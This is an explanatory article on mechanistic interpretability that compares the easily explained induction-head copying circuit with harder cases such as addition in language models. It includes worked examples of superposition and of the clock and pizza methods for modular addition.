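# Why some circuits inside language models can be explained and others resist explanation

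## What a circuit is and how researchers judge that they understand one

A language model is a program that predicts the next piece of a text from what came before. Its developers write the training procedure, but nobody writes the rules that the finished model follows. Training adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, until the predictions are good, and whatever rules the model uses are implicit in those weights. Researchers in the field of mechanistic interpretability try to recover these rules. They look for the parts of a trained model that produce a particular behaviour and try to describe what those parts compute, much as a programmer might reconstruct source code from a compiled program. A circuit is a set of such parts and the connections between them.

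One copying mechanism appears in many models and can be explained in a few sentences, but years of work have not explained how models of the same kind recall simple facts. Neel Nanda, who runs the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, described this contrast in *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, a written dialogue of December 2023 with the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt and two others. Nanda wrote that models have "real, underlying structure that can be understood" and that they also "seem super messy in a bunch of ways". He was not sure how to reconcile the two.

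### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. From then on every token position has its own running vector, the residual stream. It has hundreds of dimensions in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one. The model is a stack of layers, and each layer adds to the stream twice, once from its attention heads and once from its feed-forward part, the MLP:

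h′ = hₗ₋₁ + Attnₗ(hₗ₋₁)

hₗ = h′ + MLPₗ(h′)

Here hₗ is the stream after layer l. (The equations leave out a rescaling step called normalisation.) Because the layers only add to the stream, the final vector is the original token vector plus the contributions of every part. The model converts the final vector into a score, or logit, for each possible next token. So a researcher can ask how much each term in this sum contributed to a prediction.

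*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes two jobs that an attention head does to move information from earlier token positions to the current one. It first determines how much to draw from each position by computing a "query" vector at the current position and a "key" vector at each earlier one. Positions whose keys match the query well get large weights, and the weights sum to one. The head also determines what information to copy. It computes a "value" vector at each position, passes the weighted sum of the values through another matrix, and adds the result to the stream at the current position. The two jobs use different matrices, so researchers can study them separately.

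An MLP neuron reads the stream at one position, computes a single number (its activation), and adds a fixed output vector multiplied by that number to the stream at the same position. The activation comes from a nonlinear function, in the simplest case a ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. An MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions.

Because the residual stream only adds up what is written to it, researchers can multiply an early part's output matrix by a later part's input matrix to find the direct connection between them, even across many layers. Elhage and colleagues call the result a virtual weight. They estimate that at layer 25 of a 50-layer model, the neurons that have already written to the stream outnumber its dimensions by a hundred to one, and about as many neurons in later layers will read from it. Because so many neurons share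 far fewer dimensions, some virtual weights are useless or harmful by-products, which researchers call interference weights.

The 2021 work covered only models of at most two layers with the MLPs removed, citing "much less success in understanding MLP layers so far". This was an early hint that the hard cases would involve MLP layers.

### Features, and why single neurons are hard to read

A feature is a property of the input that the model represents. Chris Olah's talk *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability* gives examples from image models, including a car detector, a curve detector and a floppy-ear detector, each of which can be a single neuron. In language models, a feature more often corresponds to a direction, which is a mixture of many activations. The length of the activation vector along that direction measures how strongly the feature is present. The survey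 *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) treats this account of features as directions as a useful approximation with known exceptions.

Most individual neurons in language models are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several apparently unrelated things. Under the survey's definition, a neuron is polysemantic only if it is strongly active for two distinct concepts and changing its activation alters the model's behaviour on both. Polysemanticity quickly becomes an obstacle to explaining a model one neuron at a time.

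The best-known explanation is the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a model represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them directions that overlap slightly. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed that small networks do exactly this under the right conditions. They trained networks to squeeze a list of feature values x into fewer dimensions and then recover it:

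h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Column i of the matrix W is the direction assigned to feature i, and b is a bias, a constant added to each readout. If a network has five features to represent in two dimensions and they are active most of the time, it keeps the two most important ones, at right angles to each other, and drops the rest. If all five are equally important and each is active only 5% of the time, the network keeps them all, with their directions pointing to the corners of a regular pentagon.

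Neighbouring corners of a pentagon are 72° apart. For arrows of length one, the overlap between neighbours (their dot product) is cos 72° = 0.31, and between corners two steps apart it is cos 144° = −0.81. The readouts before the bias and the ReLU are then as follows, when the active features have the value 1:

| Active features | Readout 1 | Readout 2 | Readout 3 | Readout 4 | Readout 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
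| 1 alone | 1.00 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
| 1 and 2 (neighbours) | 1.31 | 1.31 | −0.50 | −1.62 | −0.50 |
| 1 and 3 (two steps apart) | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.19 | −0.50 | −0.50 |

When only feature 1 is active, the ReLU removes the negative readings, and a slightly negative bias reduces the two false readings of 0.31. The errors are also tolerable when two neighbouring features are active. But when features 1 and 3 are active together, their arrows add up to a short arrow pointing at feature 2, so feature 2 gets the strongest reading even though it is absent. If each feature is active 5% of the time, two or more are active together only about 2% of the time, and the bad combinations occur in about one in a hundred inputs. Because these combinations are rare, the errors are worth accepting in exchange for representing five features instead of two. A space with thousands of dimensions has room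 for far more nearly perpendicular directions than dimensions, and Elhage and colleagues suggest that real networks may be noisy simulations of much larger, sparser ones.

The pentagon also produces polysemantic neurons. If the horizontal axis is a neuron and feature 1 points along it, the neuron's activation is 1 for feature 1 and 0.31 for features 2 and 5, which may be unrelated.

Superposition is not the only possible cause of polysemantic neurons. Two features in two dimensions, at right angles to each other but tilted 45° from the neuron axes, make both neurons polysemantic without any superposition. Rotating the axes would give each feature its own neuron, which is impossible with five features in two dimensions. Barez and colleagues cite a 2024 result by Lecomte and others in which polysemantic neurons arose in networks that had enough neurons for every feature. A neuron might also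 track one coherent concept that people have no word for, and so look polysemantic only to the person inspecting it. Elhage and colleagues demonstrated that superposition can happen, but in late 2026 researchers were openly disputing whether it explains the polysemantic neurons in large language models.

### Interventions and replacement parts

A part being active when the model performs a task is weak evidence that it contributes to the task. The standard test is ablation, in which researchers fix the part's output at zero or at its average over many inputs and see what changes. Activation patching is a more precise test. Researchers run the model on two inputs that differ in a single respect, copy one activation from one run into the other, and measure how much of the difference in output this reproduces.

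Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, illustrate both methods. They showed three models of three to four billion parameters a short list of sentences with nonsense labels, complaints marked "bar" and compliments marked "foo", and then a new sentence to label. For patching, they used a second prompt with the two labels swapped. In the model Qwen3-4B, the swap changes the relative odds of the two labels more than a thousandfold. Copying the keys and values at the label tokens, at every layer, reproduces the whole shift, but this is uninformative because the prompts differ only at those tokens, so the same would be true of any transformer. Copying only the values, and only in layers 21 to 29, is more informative. It reproduces 86% of the effect, which locates the label's identity in what the upper heads copy.

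Gao and Gao's ablations show why controls matter. They had identified heads that write each sentence's class onto the label after it. Switching off six of these heads did no more damage than switching off six random heads from the same layers, because about twenty heads perform this function.

Ablation and patching work on whatever units the researcher picks, and if neurons are polysemantic they are poor units. A sparse autoencoder is an attempt to find better ones. It is a second network, trained to rewrite a model's activation vector h as a combination of directions from a large dictionary, D, using only a few of them at a time. Training minimises

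‖h − Dz‖² + λ‖z‖₁

where z lists how much of each direction to use. The first term penalises inaccuracy, the second penalises using many directions, and λ sets the exchange rate. Given the two numbers inside the pentagon network, a successful autoencoder with five dictionary entries would return the five original features. A transcoder has the same sparse middle but a different task: it takes an MLP layer's input and predicts the layer's output, so it stands in for the computation and not just for the vector. Researchers can then trace which features influenced which others on the way to one particular answer, and draw the result as an attribution graph.

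The features an autoencoder finds may reflect the structure of the data rather than the quantities the model computes with. Lucius Bushnaq raised this concern in a comment on the dialogue between Greenblatt, Nanda and colleagues. He imagined a network that draws animals from fifty internal quantities such as furriness, size and tail length. An autoencoder trained on this network might well find a "giraffe" feature and an "elephant" feature, although the drawing part of the network uses only the fifty quantities and could draw a unicorn if they were set to the right values. A commenter writing as nostalgebraist replied that sparse features suit language models better than they suit the animal network, because language models do a vast number of different tasks but only about one at a time. Another commenter, Sam Marks, reported a partial test in which he and his collaborators trained autoencoders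 on a small model, Pythia-70m, and on the same model with randomised weights. The features from the randomised model were mostly patternless, and many were active on more than a tenth of all tokens. Autoencoders therefore do pick up something that the model acquired in training, but the test doesn't show that the model computes with those features.

### Four things "clean" can mean

Researchers who call a circuit clean may mean that it is small, that its parts have names, that it is faithful, or that it predicts what the model does on new inputs. In practice, a circuit can have some of these properties and lack others.

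Gao and Gao's labelling circuit is large, but each group of heads in it has a role that is easy to describe. About twenty heads write the class of a sentence onto its label, ninety find the labels whose class matches the new sentence and copy them, and two dozen suppress whichever label came last. Individual heads carry enough information, but none directly adds more than 0.2 to the answer's logit, so a typical answer takes at least seven of them.

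Faithfulness means that the circuit reproduces what the full model does, and for the same reasons. The usual score checks only the reproducing. Researchers ablate everything outside the circuit and compute

f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(G) − m(∅))

where m measures how strongly the model prefers the right answer, G is the full model, C is the circuit alone, and ∅ is the model with the circuit's parts ablated too. A score of 1 means full recovery, and most studies accept about 0.8. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, showed how much a good score can hide. They searched for a single circuit on a half-and-half mixture of two unrelated tasks, addition and remembering which object is in which box. The circuit for addition alone scored −0.17 on the boxes, and the circuit for the boxes alone scored 0.12 on addition, so the model evidently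 handles the two differently. The circuit from the mixture scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the boxes. It was faithful to both because it was largely two mechanisms under one name.

Prediction on new inputs is harder still. Rai and colleagues also varied individual tasks without changing the task itself, such as by asking about the eighth object in the list instead of the first. In one model, the circuit found for the first object scored 0.93 on the first object and 0.27 on the eighth. Across 136 pairs of variants in three models, only 43 pairs had circuits that each worked on the other variant. In 86 pairs only one circuit did, and in 7 neither did. Gao and Gao ran a stricter test, using a formula they had fitted to the heads' attention on prompts with twelve examples. The formula correctly predicted attention on prompts with one example per label but failed on longer prompts.

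Whether a circuit appears specific to its task can depend on the units and search method used to find it. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) extracted circuits for six tasks in five models, first using whole heads and MLP blocks as units, then using single neurons. With the larger units, the parts common to at least half the examples made up a median of 89% of each example's circuit, which suggests a stable mechanism. Yet removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit. With neurons, the damage was specific to the task, but the common parts made up only about 4% of each example's circuit. These figures come from one search method. When a second method was applied to the same task, the two methods' circuits overlapped less than the circuits the first method found for different tasks. A mechanism in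 the model should not change with the search procedure, so some apparent properties of circuits are probably properties of the tools used to find them.

Prediction is the most demanding of the four meanings and the most useful for comparing cases. A circuit is legible in this sense if a short description predicts what it does, including on new inputs. It is tangled if nobody has found such a description, though one may exist.

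Greenblatt argued in the dialogue that a description of a large model should recover something like 99% of its performance. He reasoned that a much weaker model also gets right most of what GPT-4 does, so an explanation that recovers less than about 98% describes a system no better than GPT-3.5 and may omit everything that made the stronger model worth worrying about. Nanda found the point compelling but resisted the number, because he thought the differences that matter for safety lie in a few crucial places rather than being spread thinly across everything. He also argued that an ablation pushes a model into internal states it would never otherwise reach, so some of the lost performance may reflect damage from the ablation rather than a gap in understanding. His opponents saw no reason to assume that the explanation wasn't simply wrong. By July 2025, when Rob Wiblin interviewed him for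 the 80,000 Hours podcast, Nanda had stopped hoping for full reverse-engineering and regarded the field as one useful tool among many.

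## Induction heads: a two-step circuit for copying

A name that has appeared once in a story will probably appear again, and when its first half does, a language model can complete it by copying the rest from the earlier occurrence. Elhage and colleagues (2021) found a circuit that does this in small models without MLPs. The circuit finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts whatever came after it, using two attention heads in different layers. The second is called an induction head, by analogy with inductive reasoning, because it predicts what will follow a token from what followed it before.

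### The circuit on one sequence

Suppose a tokenizer splits the name "Marlowe" into "Mar" and "lowe", and the model's input is "Marlowe knocked and Mar". A previous-token head in the first layer attends from each position to the one before it and copies the identity of the token there. Each position then encodes both its own token and the one before it.

| Position | Token | Mark left by the first head | Does the mark match the current token, "Mar"? |
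|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mar | start of text | no |
| 2 | lowe | after "Mar" | yes |
| 3 | knocked | after "lowe" | no |
| 4 | and | after "knocked" | no |
| 5 (current) | Mar | after "and" | no |

The induction head, in the second layer, forms its query from the current token and its keys from the marks. Only the key at position 2 matches the query, so the head attends there and copies that position's token by raising the logit of "lowe". If the text contains no earlier "Mar", the head attends to the start of the text and adds almost nothing.

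The weights show how the second head reads what the first one wrote. Let e(t) be the vector for token t, and let P be the matrix through which the previous-token head copies. After the first layer, the stream at position j contains

xⱼ = e(tⱼ) + P e(tⱼ₋₁)

The induction head has a query matrix Q and a key matrix K. Its attention score from the current position i to position j is

(Q xᵢ) · (K xⱼ) = xᵢᵀ QᵀK xⱼ

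Each x has two parts, so the score expands into four terms. The one that matters for induction is

e(tᵢ)ᵀ (QᵀK P) e(tⱼ₋₁)

It compares the current token with the predecessor of the token at j. The matrix in brackets is a virtual weight, and if it gives high scores to pairs of identical tokens, the head attends to position j when the token before it matches the current one. The head's value and output matrices must then map the token at j to its own logit. Elhage and colleagues call this arrangement K-composition because one head's output enters another head's keys. Heads can also compose through their queries or values.

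A one-layer model cannot form an induction head, because a key in the first layer depends only on the token at its own position. The one-layer models that Elhage and colleagues examined copied more crudely, using learned associations among particular tokens. For example, they completed "R" with "alph" if " Ralph" had appeared earlier. Each head's associations fill a table of about 2.5 billion entries, so a person can look up any one entry but cannot hold the whole table in mind. The two-layer circuit replaces many of these entries with a rule that applies to any token.

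Elhage and colleagues tested the rule on random tokens repeated in the same order, where ordinary word statistics are useless, and the heads still attended to the right places. They also checked the eigenvalues of the heads' matrices (the factors by which a matrix stretches its characteristic directions). A matrix that maps tokens to themselves should have mostly positive eigenvalues, while a random matrix has about as many negative ones as positive ones. In every induction head, the eigenvalues of both the matching matrix and the copying matrix were strongly positive. According to a later correction, a software bug had hidden some connections, and two of the induction heads also read from a head that attends to the last several tokens.

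### From small models to large ones

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, looked for induction heads in 34 models with up to 13 billion parameters. They could not reverse-engineer the heads from the weights of models with MLPs, so they defined an induction head by its behaviour. On a repeated random sequence, the head must attend to the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence, and its output must raise the attended token's logit.

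In models with more than one layer, induction heads formed abruptly, roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens into training. Over the same period, the models became much better at in-context learning, so their predictions improved more over the course of a text. Olsson and colleagues measured this as the gap in prediction loss between the 50th and the 500th token. The gap grew from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 nats, at which point the correct token got about one and a half times as much probability at the 500th position as at the 50th, on a geometric average. The change left a visible bump in the training curve.

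The changes on individual tokens fit the rule, including where the rule predicts the wrong token. On the opening of *Harry Potter*, one model improved sharply at finishing "The Dursleys", which occurs several times. It got worse at the first "Mrs Potter", because "Mrs" had been followed by "Dursley" both times it appeared earlier.

Olsson and colleagues then modified the architecture so that each head could mix the key at one position with the key at the position before, which built in the function of the previous-token head. One-layer models now went through the sudden change, and two-layer models went through it earlier. In small attention-only models, ablating the induction heads removed almost all in-context learning as they measured it.

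The researchers ran no ablations on their full-scale models and had only about 15 snapshots of each one's training. Their larger hypothesis, that induction heads account for most in-context learning in large models, therefore rested on timing and on the resemblance to small models. They acknowledged that the sudden change might be the moment when a model first learns to combine layers, so that many mechanisms form at once.

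Later experiments have mostly gone against the larger hypothesis, at least for what people usually call in-context learning, which is picking up a task from a few examples in the prompt. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads with function-vector heads, whose output encodes the task itself, such as "give the antonym". They studied 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. Ablating induction heads lowered accuracy on tasks learned from examples. But some heads score high as both types, and when the top 2% of function-vector heads were left intact, ablating induction heads in models above a billion parameters did about as much damage as ablating random heads. On the measure Olsson and colleagues had used, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in models above 345 million parameters, though the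 difference shrank with size, so the two studies had largely measured different things. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) similarly reports that ablating function-vector heads does more harm early in a text, while the harm from ablating induction heads grows with position.

Yin and Steinhardt also saw many function-vector heads start out as induction heads during training, but never the reverse. They speculated that induction helps a model learn the more abstract mechanism. In *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) tested whether the sudden formation of induction heads is a necessary step. They trained two one-billion-parameter models from scratch, one normally and the other with no training signal at positions where induction would give the right token. The second model ended up 66% less accurate at repeating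 random sequences, and it never showed the abrupt change. It still learned tasks whose answers cannot be copied from the prompt. Across 34 such tasks it averaged 19.5%, against 20.6% for the normal model, and when the examples never contained the right answer it did better, at 22.1% against 15.1%. Both models acquired these abilities at similar points in training. So the coincidence in timing between induction heads and in-context learning was weak evidence that copying underlies the wider ability.

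None of this weakens the account of the copying itself. If anything, the experiment by Şahin and colleagues supports it, because removing the signal for one rule mostly removed the ability that the rule explains.

### Heads change, the rule stays

A description of a circuit is less useful if the circuit disappears with further training or looks different in the next model. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) tracked circuits over 300 billion tokens of training in the Pythia models, a public family with saved checkpoints. The models they analysed had 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. In most of them, induction heads appeared soon after 2 billion tokens, regardless of the model's size.

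The individual heads were less stable. In Pythia-160M, a head that continues sequences such as days of the week lost this role late in training, just as another head took it over. The algorithm changed much less. Tigges and colleagues found that in a circuit that uses induction heads to help choose between two names, the importance of each step stayed roughly constant after the circuit had formed. Larger models used more components for the same task. The evidence comes from one model family and from tasks simple enough for small models, and Tigges and colleagues warn that harder tasks may allow more varied algorithms.

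Other work also finds copying spread over several interchangeable heads. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) reports that in Pythia-160M some induction heads grew stronger as others weakened, while in a 14-million-parameter model they mostly strengthened or weakened together. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) describes 1.7-billion-parameter models with a dedicated copying component. These models formed 4 induction heads, compared with 13 to 15 in ordinary models of that size. A description of the copying rule therefore carries over to other models better than a list of heads does.

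Even the algorithm behind the rule can vary. Olsson and colleagues saw evidence of a second version in GPT-2, in which the earlier head finds a previous copy of the current token and retrieves its position. The induction head then shifts that position forward by one and attends there. Both versions produce the same copying behavior, but a researcher who expected the first would misread the weights of the second.

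### What else the heads do

A head's role is less clear when researchers look at everything it does on ordinary text. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) used autoencoder features to survey GPT-2 small and found that only 14 of its 144 heads plausibly do a single job, which suggests that about 90% do at least two. This figure is rough because the method can miss a pattern that unites a head's features, but an ablation confirmed that one of the heads contributes to two different tasks.

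Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *HeadVis*, examined heads in Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5. One early head, already known for helping measure line length, also links the two tokens of a year such as 1776 and the pieces of long words. The three jobs form separate clusters in the activations. A polysemantic head is in one respect easier to deal with than a polysemantic neuron, because it can write its different jobs in different directions, and later parts of the model can then distinguish them from that head alone. A neuron writes in only one direction, so later parts need other neurons to tell its meanings apart. A head can therefore be polysemantic without superposition, but Luger and colleagues did not determine whether this is true of the early head.

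Some induction heads copy more than tokens. Olsson and colleagues had already found heads in their largest model that copied random sequences and matched words across English, French and German. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025), Feucht, Todd and colleagues separated two kinds of copying in four models of about 7 to 8 billion parameters. To find heads that carry whole words, they patched each head's output just before a word of several tokens began and measured the effect on the word's second token. A head that raises the second token's probability this early is probably carrying the whole word, not just its next token. These concept induction heads attend to the end of the earlier word, whereas token induction heads attend to the next token. Only a few heads do both.

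Ablating token heads and ablating concept heads had clearly different effects in three of the four models, though the results were less clear in Pythia-6.9B. Without the token heads, a model fails to copy nonsense but can still translate. With 32 token heads ablated, Llama-2-7B paraphrased a sentence it was supposed to repeat, and Llama-3-8B rewrote a Python loop as an equivalent one-line expression. Ablating the concept heads makes a model worse at translating and giving synonyms but leaves literal copying intact. When Feucht and colleagues moved the concept heads' outputs from a Spanish–Italian translation prompt into a Japanese–Chinese one, the model produced the word from the first prompt in Chinese, so these heads seem to copy something close to a meaning.

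Luger and colleagues traced one of these looser forms of induction in detail. In a poem, the head attends from "gleam" to the line break that followed "dream", which makes another line break more likely. The copying step is the same as in literal induction. Only the matching step is looser, because it compares vowel sounds at the ends of lines instead of tokens. The circuit still has two steps, but a complete description now has to specify what counts as a match, which in other heads can be an antonym, a translation or a family relation.

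### Why this circuit might be legible

The literal version of the rule is exact because "the same token" means the same thing for every token. Researchers can therefore generate unlimited tests in which the rule alone determines the answer, and a wrong description would soon fail. The year-linking behaviour in Claude Haiku 3.5 is less simple than it first looked. Luger and colleagues tested the years one by one and found that the head attends strongly only up to 1986, even though the tokenizer splits every year from 1000 to 1999 in the same way. They also studied a head that seems to pick out whatever content is about to be repeated, but could not describe it precisely enough to test the description.

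The rule also applies often. In the training data that Şahin and colleagues used, 31.7% of tokens complete a pair that has already occurred in the same context. Withholding the training signal at those positions left the model with fewer and weaker induction heads, while withholding it at the same number of random positions hardly affected copying. Frequent use explains why models develop heads for the rule. Whether it also makes those heads easy to interpret is less clear, though it may help them specialise. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) reports that the strongest induction head in Gemma-2-2B is nearly inactive on generic text until a repetition activates it.

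Finally, the circuit relies mostly on attention. Once the attention pattern is fixed, a head's output is a linear function of its input, so researchers can work out the link between successive heads from the virtual weights. The nonlinear activation in an MLP layer prevents this, and MLP layers hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters. In ordinary models, though, copying depends on more than attention. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) tested eight small open models and found that ablating the MLP block in the same layer as the strongest induction head hurt copying at least as much as ablating the head. The circuit found in a two-layer model without MLPs therefore leaves out something that larger models rely on when they copy. The result doesn't show that MLP neurons take part in the matching, because ablating a whole block disturbs many things at once.

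## Addition: an exact algorithm in a small network, overlapping rules of thumb in a language model

Addition is a harder test than copying because MLP layers are essential to the computation. Researchers have studied it in tiny transformers trained only on one kind of addition, and in language models with billions of parameters that learned it from ordinary text. They found an exact formula in some of the tiny networks but only several partial descriptions in the language models, and researchers disagree about whether these descriptions together form an algorithm.

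### An exact method in a small network

In modular addition, the answer is the remainder after dividing a + b by a fixed number n, the modulus. On a clock, for example, three hours after ten o'clock is one o'clock, because 13 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 12. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer on modular addition with n = 113. It had four attention heads and 512 MLP neurons, and its training data contained 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. The network first memorised these pairs and failed on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the data, its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose to nearly 100%, a delayed improvement called grokking. The network must have learned a method, because memorising the training pairs could not give it the answers to unseen ones.

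The method turns numbers into angles. Choose a whole number k, the frequency, and let w = 2πk/n. The network's embedding, its table of vectors for the input tokens, places the number a on a circle at the angle wa, so that its coordinates are cos(wa) and sin(wa). It does the same for b. The attention and MLP layers then multiply these coordinates and combine the products:

cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

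sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

This adds the two angles. A full turn leads back to the starting point, so a sum that exceeds n wraps around by itself. The output weights then compare the result with each candidate answer c:

cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b)) sin(wc)

The values cos(wc) and sin(wc) are constants stored in the weights, so this step needs no further multiplication of inputs. The cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer. The network adds these cosines for a few frequencies, and the total is the logit of c.

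Take n = 7, a = 3 and b = 5, so that the right answer is 8 − 7 = 1. With k = 1, each step around the circle is 51.4°. The number 3 is at 154.3°, with coordinates (−0.90, 0.43), and the number 5 is at 257.1°, with coordinates (−0.22, −0.97). The first identity gives (−0.90)(−0.22) − (0.43)(−0.97) = 0.62, and the second gives (0.43)(−0.22) + (−0.90)(−0.97) = 0.78. These are the coordinates of the point at 51.4°, the position of the number 1. The scores for all seven candidates are:

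| Candidate c | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.50 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| 2 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.50 |
| 3 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.50 |
| 4 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.50 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.50 |
| 6 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.50 |

With only one frequency, the right answer scores 0.38 higher than the runners-up. Each frequency has different runners-up, so adding all three widens the lead to 3.5. Using several frequencies matters much more when the modulus is large, because with n = 113 a single frequency would put the right answer ahead by only 0.0015.

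Nanda and colleagues found this method in the trained network's weights and activations. The vectors for the input numbers have significant components at only six frequencies, and later parts of the network use five of them (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). The matrix that maps neuron activations to logits has 113 × 512 entries, but ten directions, a sine and a cosine for each of these five frequencies, reproduce it with an error below 0.55%. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a quadratic expression in the sines and cosines of a single frequency accounts for more than 85% of the variance in activation.

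The ablations are stronger evidence. The researchers measured the loss, which falls as the network gives more probability to the right answers. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the logits raised the loss considerably, while removing any other frequency did not raise it. Removing everything except the five lowered the loss by 70%. Removing the ten directions from the neuron activations raised the loss to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 from uniform guessing.

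A weighted sum of the five cosines accounts for 95% of the variance in all 1.4 million logits, one for each combination of a, b and c. Replacing the real logits with the formula's values lowered the loss, so the remaining 5% appears to be mostly noise rather than a missing part of the method. This circuit is legible in the strict sense, because a few lines of trigonometry predict what the network does on every possible input.

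The network became this tidy only late in training. The circuit formed between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes through the data, while the network still held memorised answers and performed poorly on unseen pairs. The network began to generalise only after weight decay, a constant pressure towards smaller weights, had removed the memorised answers. Without weight decay or a similar pressure, the networks never made this delayed shift from memorising to generalising. The finished circuit is therefore easy to read partly because training continued long enough to remove the memorised answers, which the circuit had made redundant.

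### Clock and pizza

A slightly different network learns a different method. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained one-layer transformers on addition with modulus 59. The networks with normal attention used the method described above, which the researchers named the clock. In the other networks, every head gave all positions the same fixed weight, so the heads could add the two input vectors but not multiply them. These networks used another method, the pizza.

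The pizza starts from the midpoint between the two numbers on the circle. If E(a) is the point for a, then

½(E(a) + E(b)) = cos(w(a−b)/2) · (cos(w(a+b)/2), sin(w(a+b)/2))

The midpoint lies in the direction of half the summed angle, or in the opposite direction when the first factor is negative. In both cases, doubling the midpoint's angle gives the answer. In the example with modulus 7, the midpoint of 3 and 5 is at 205.7°. Doubling gives 411.4°, which is equivalent to 51.4°, the position of 1. The numbers 2 and 6 have the same sum, and their midpoint is on the opposite side of the centre, at 25.7°, which also doubles to 51.4°. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on a single line through the centre, and the lines for different sums divide the disc into slices. An MLP layer can double the angle using absolute values, which ReLU neurons compute easily.

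The pizza method gives each candidate the score

|cos(w(a−b)/2)| · cos(w(a+b−c))

The extra factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre. It is 0.62 for 3 and 5 but only 0.22 for 2 and 6, so the method gives a weak signal when the two numbers are nearly opposite each other on the circle.

This weakness let Zhong and colleagues tell the methods apart. When they kept only one circle in a fixed-attention network, the pizza formula explained 99% of the variance in its logits, compared with 75% for the clock formula. The reduced network answered only 33% of pairs correctly and failed completely at particular values of a − b. With three circles it reached 91%, because circles with different frequencies are weak on different pairs. In the network with normal attention, accuracy did not depend on a − b, and three circles were enough to answer every pair correctly. When the researchers trained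 networks with attention partway between fixed and normal, the method changed quite sharply from the pizza to the clock as attention became more normal. In wider networks, the change happened closer to normal attention.

Many of the networks fit neither description well. Only 34% of the one-layer networks, and between 6% and 12% of those with two to four layers, arranged the input numbers in clean circles. The criterion was strict, but some of the other networks clearly placed the numbers along a line or a more complicated curve, which the researchers left for later work. Even a tiny network that does one simple task with perfect accuracy may not have an obvious explanation.

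### What the MLP layer computes

Zhong and colleagues ran every possible input through the MLP layer and established that it doubles the angle, but this did not explain how its neurons do so. In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) explained the neurons' computation as a form of numerical integration, which estimates the area under a curve by adding up the areas of thin rectangles.

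They studied a pizza network with 512 neurons and four main frequencies. Each neuron mostly handles one frequency and has its own phase φ, meaning a shift in where its input wave peaks. The phase of its output wave is almost exactly double the phase of its input wave. If there were infinitely many neurons with evenly spread phases, their sum would be an integral with a known value:

∫ ReLU[cos(w(a+b)/2 + φ)] · cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(w(a+b−c))

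where φ runs from −π to π. The right-hand side is the score that the network needs. (The formula leaves out the factor that depends on a − b.) The real network has on the order of a hundred neurons for each frequency, and each neuron contributes one rectangle to the estimate of the integral. Across all inputs, the rectangles miss the true value by only 3 to 5% on average.

Yip and colleagues also proved a limit on this error from the weights alone, without testing every input. The limit was between 48% and 70%, depending on the frequency. A limit of 100% or more would be worthless, so this result shows that the explanation captures something real about the layer. The limit is far looser than the measured error because the researchers could not account for how errors from unevenly spaced rectangles cancel out.

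They also found that the clock formula fits this pizza network's logits better than the pizza formula does, with an R² (the share of variance explained) of 0.98 against 0.86. The neurons carry a weaker second wave at twice their main frequency, and it contributes most where the pizza signal is weakest. This second wave largely corrects the pizza method's main flaw and makes the output look like the clock's, so a researcher who examined only the output would have named the wrong method.

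Of 151 networks that Yip and colleagues trained from different random starting points, 100 had matching input and output frequencies in every neuron. In those 100, integration errors were below 10% for 82% of the frequencies. The explanation holds for most of the networks, but some need a different or more complicated one.

### One description for all the variants

By this point, one simple task had several explanations. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, proposed that all of them describe versions of one strategy. The strategy resembles the Chinese remainder theorem, which says that a number can be recovered from its remainders after division by several smaller numbers with no common factors. For example, 10 is the only whole number from 0 to 90 that leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7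 and remainder 10 when divided by 13.

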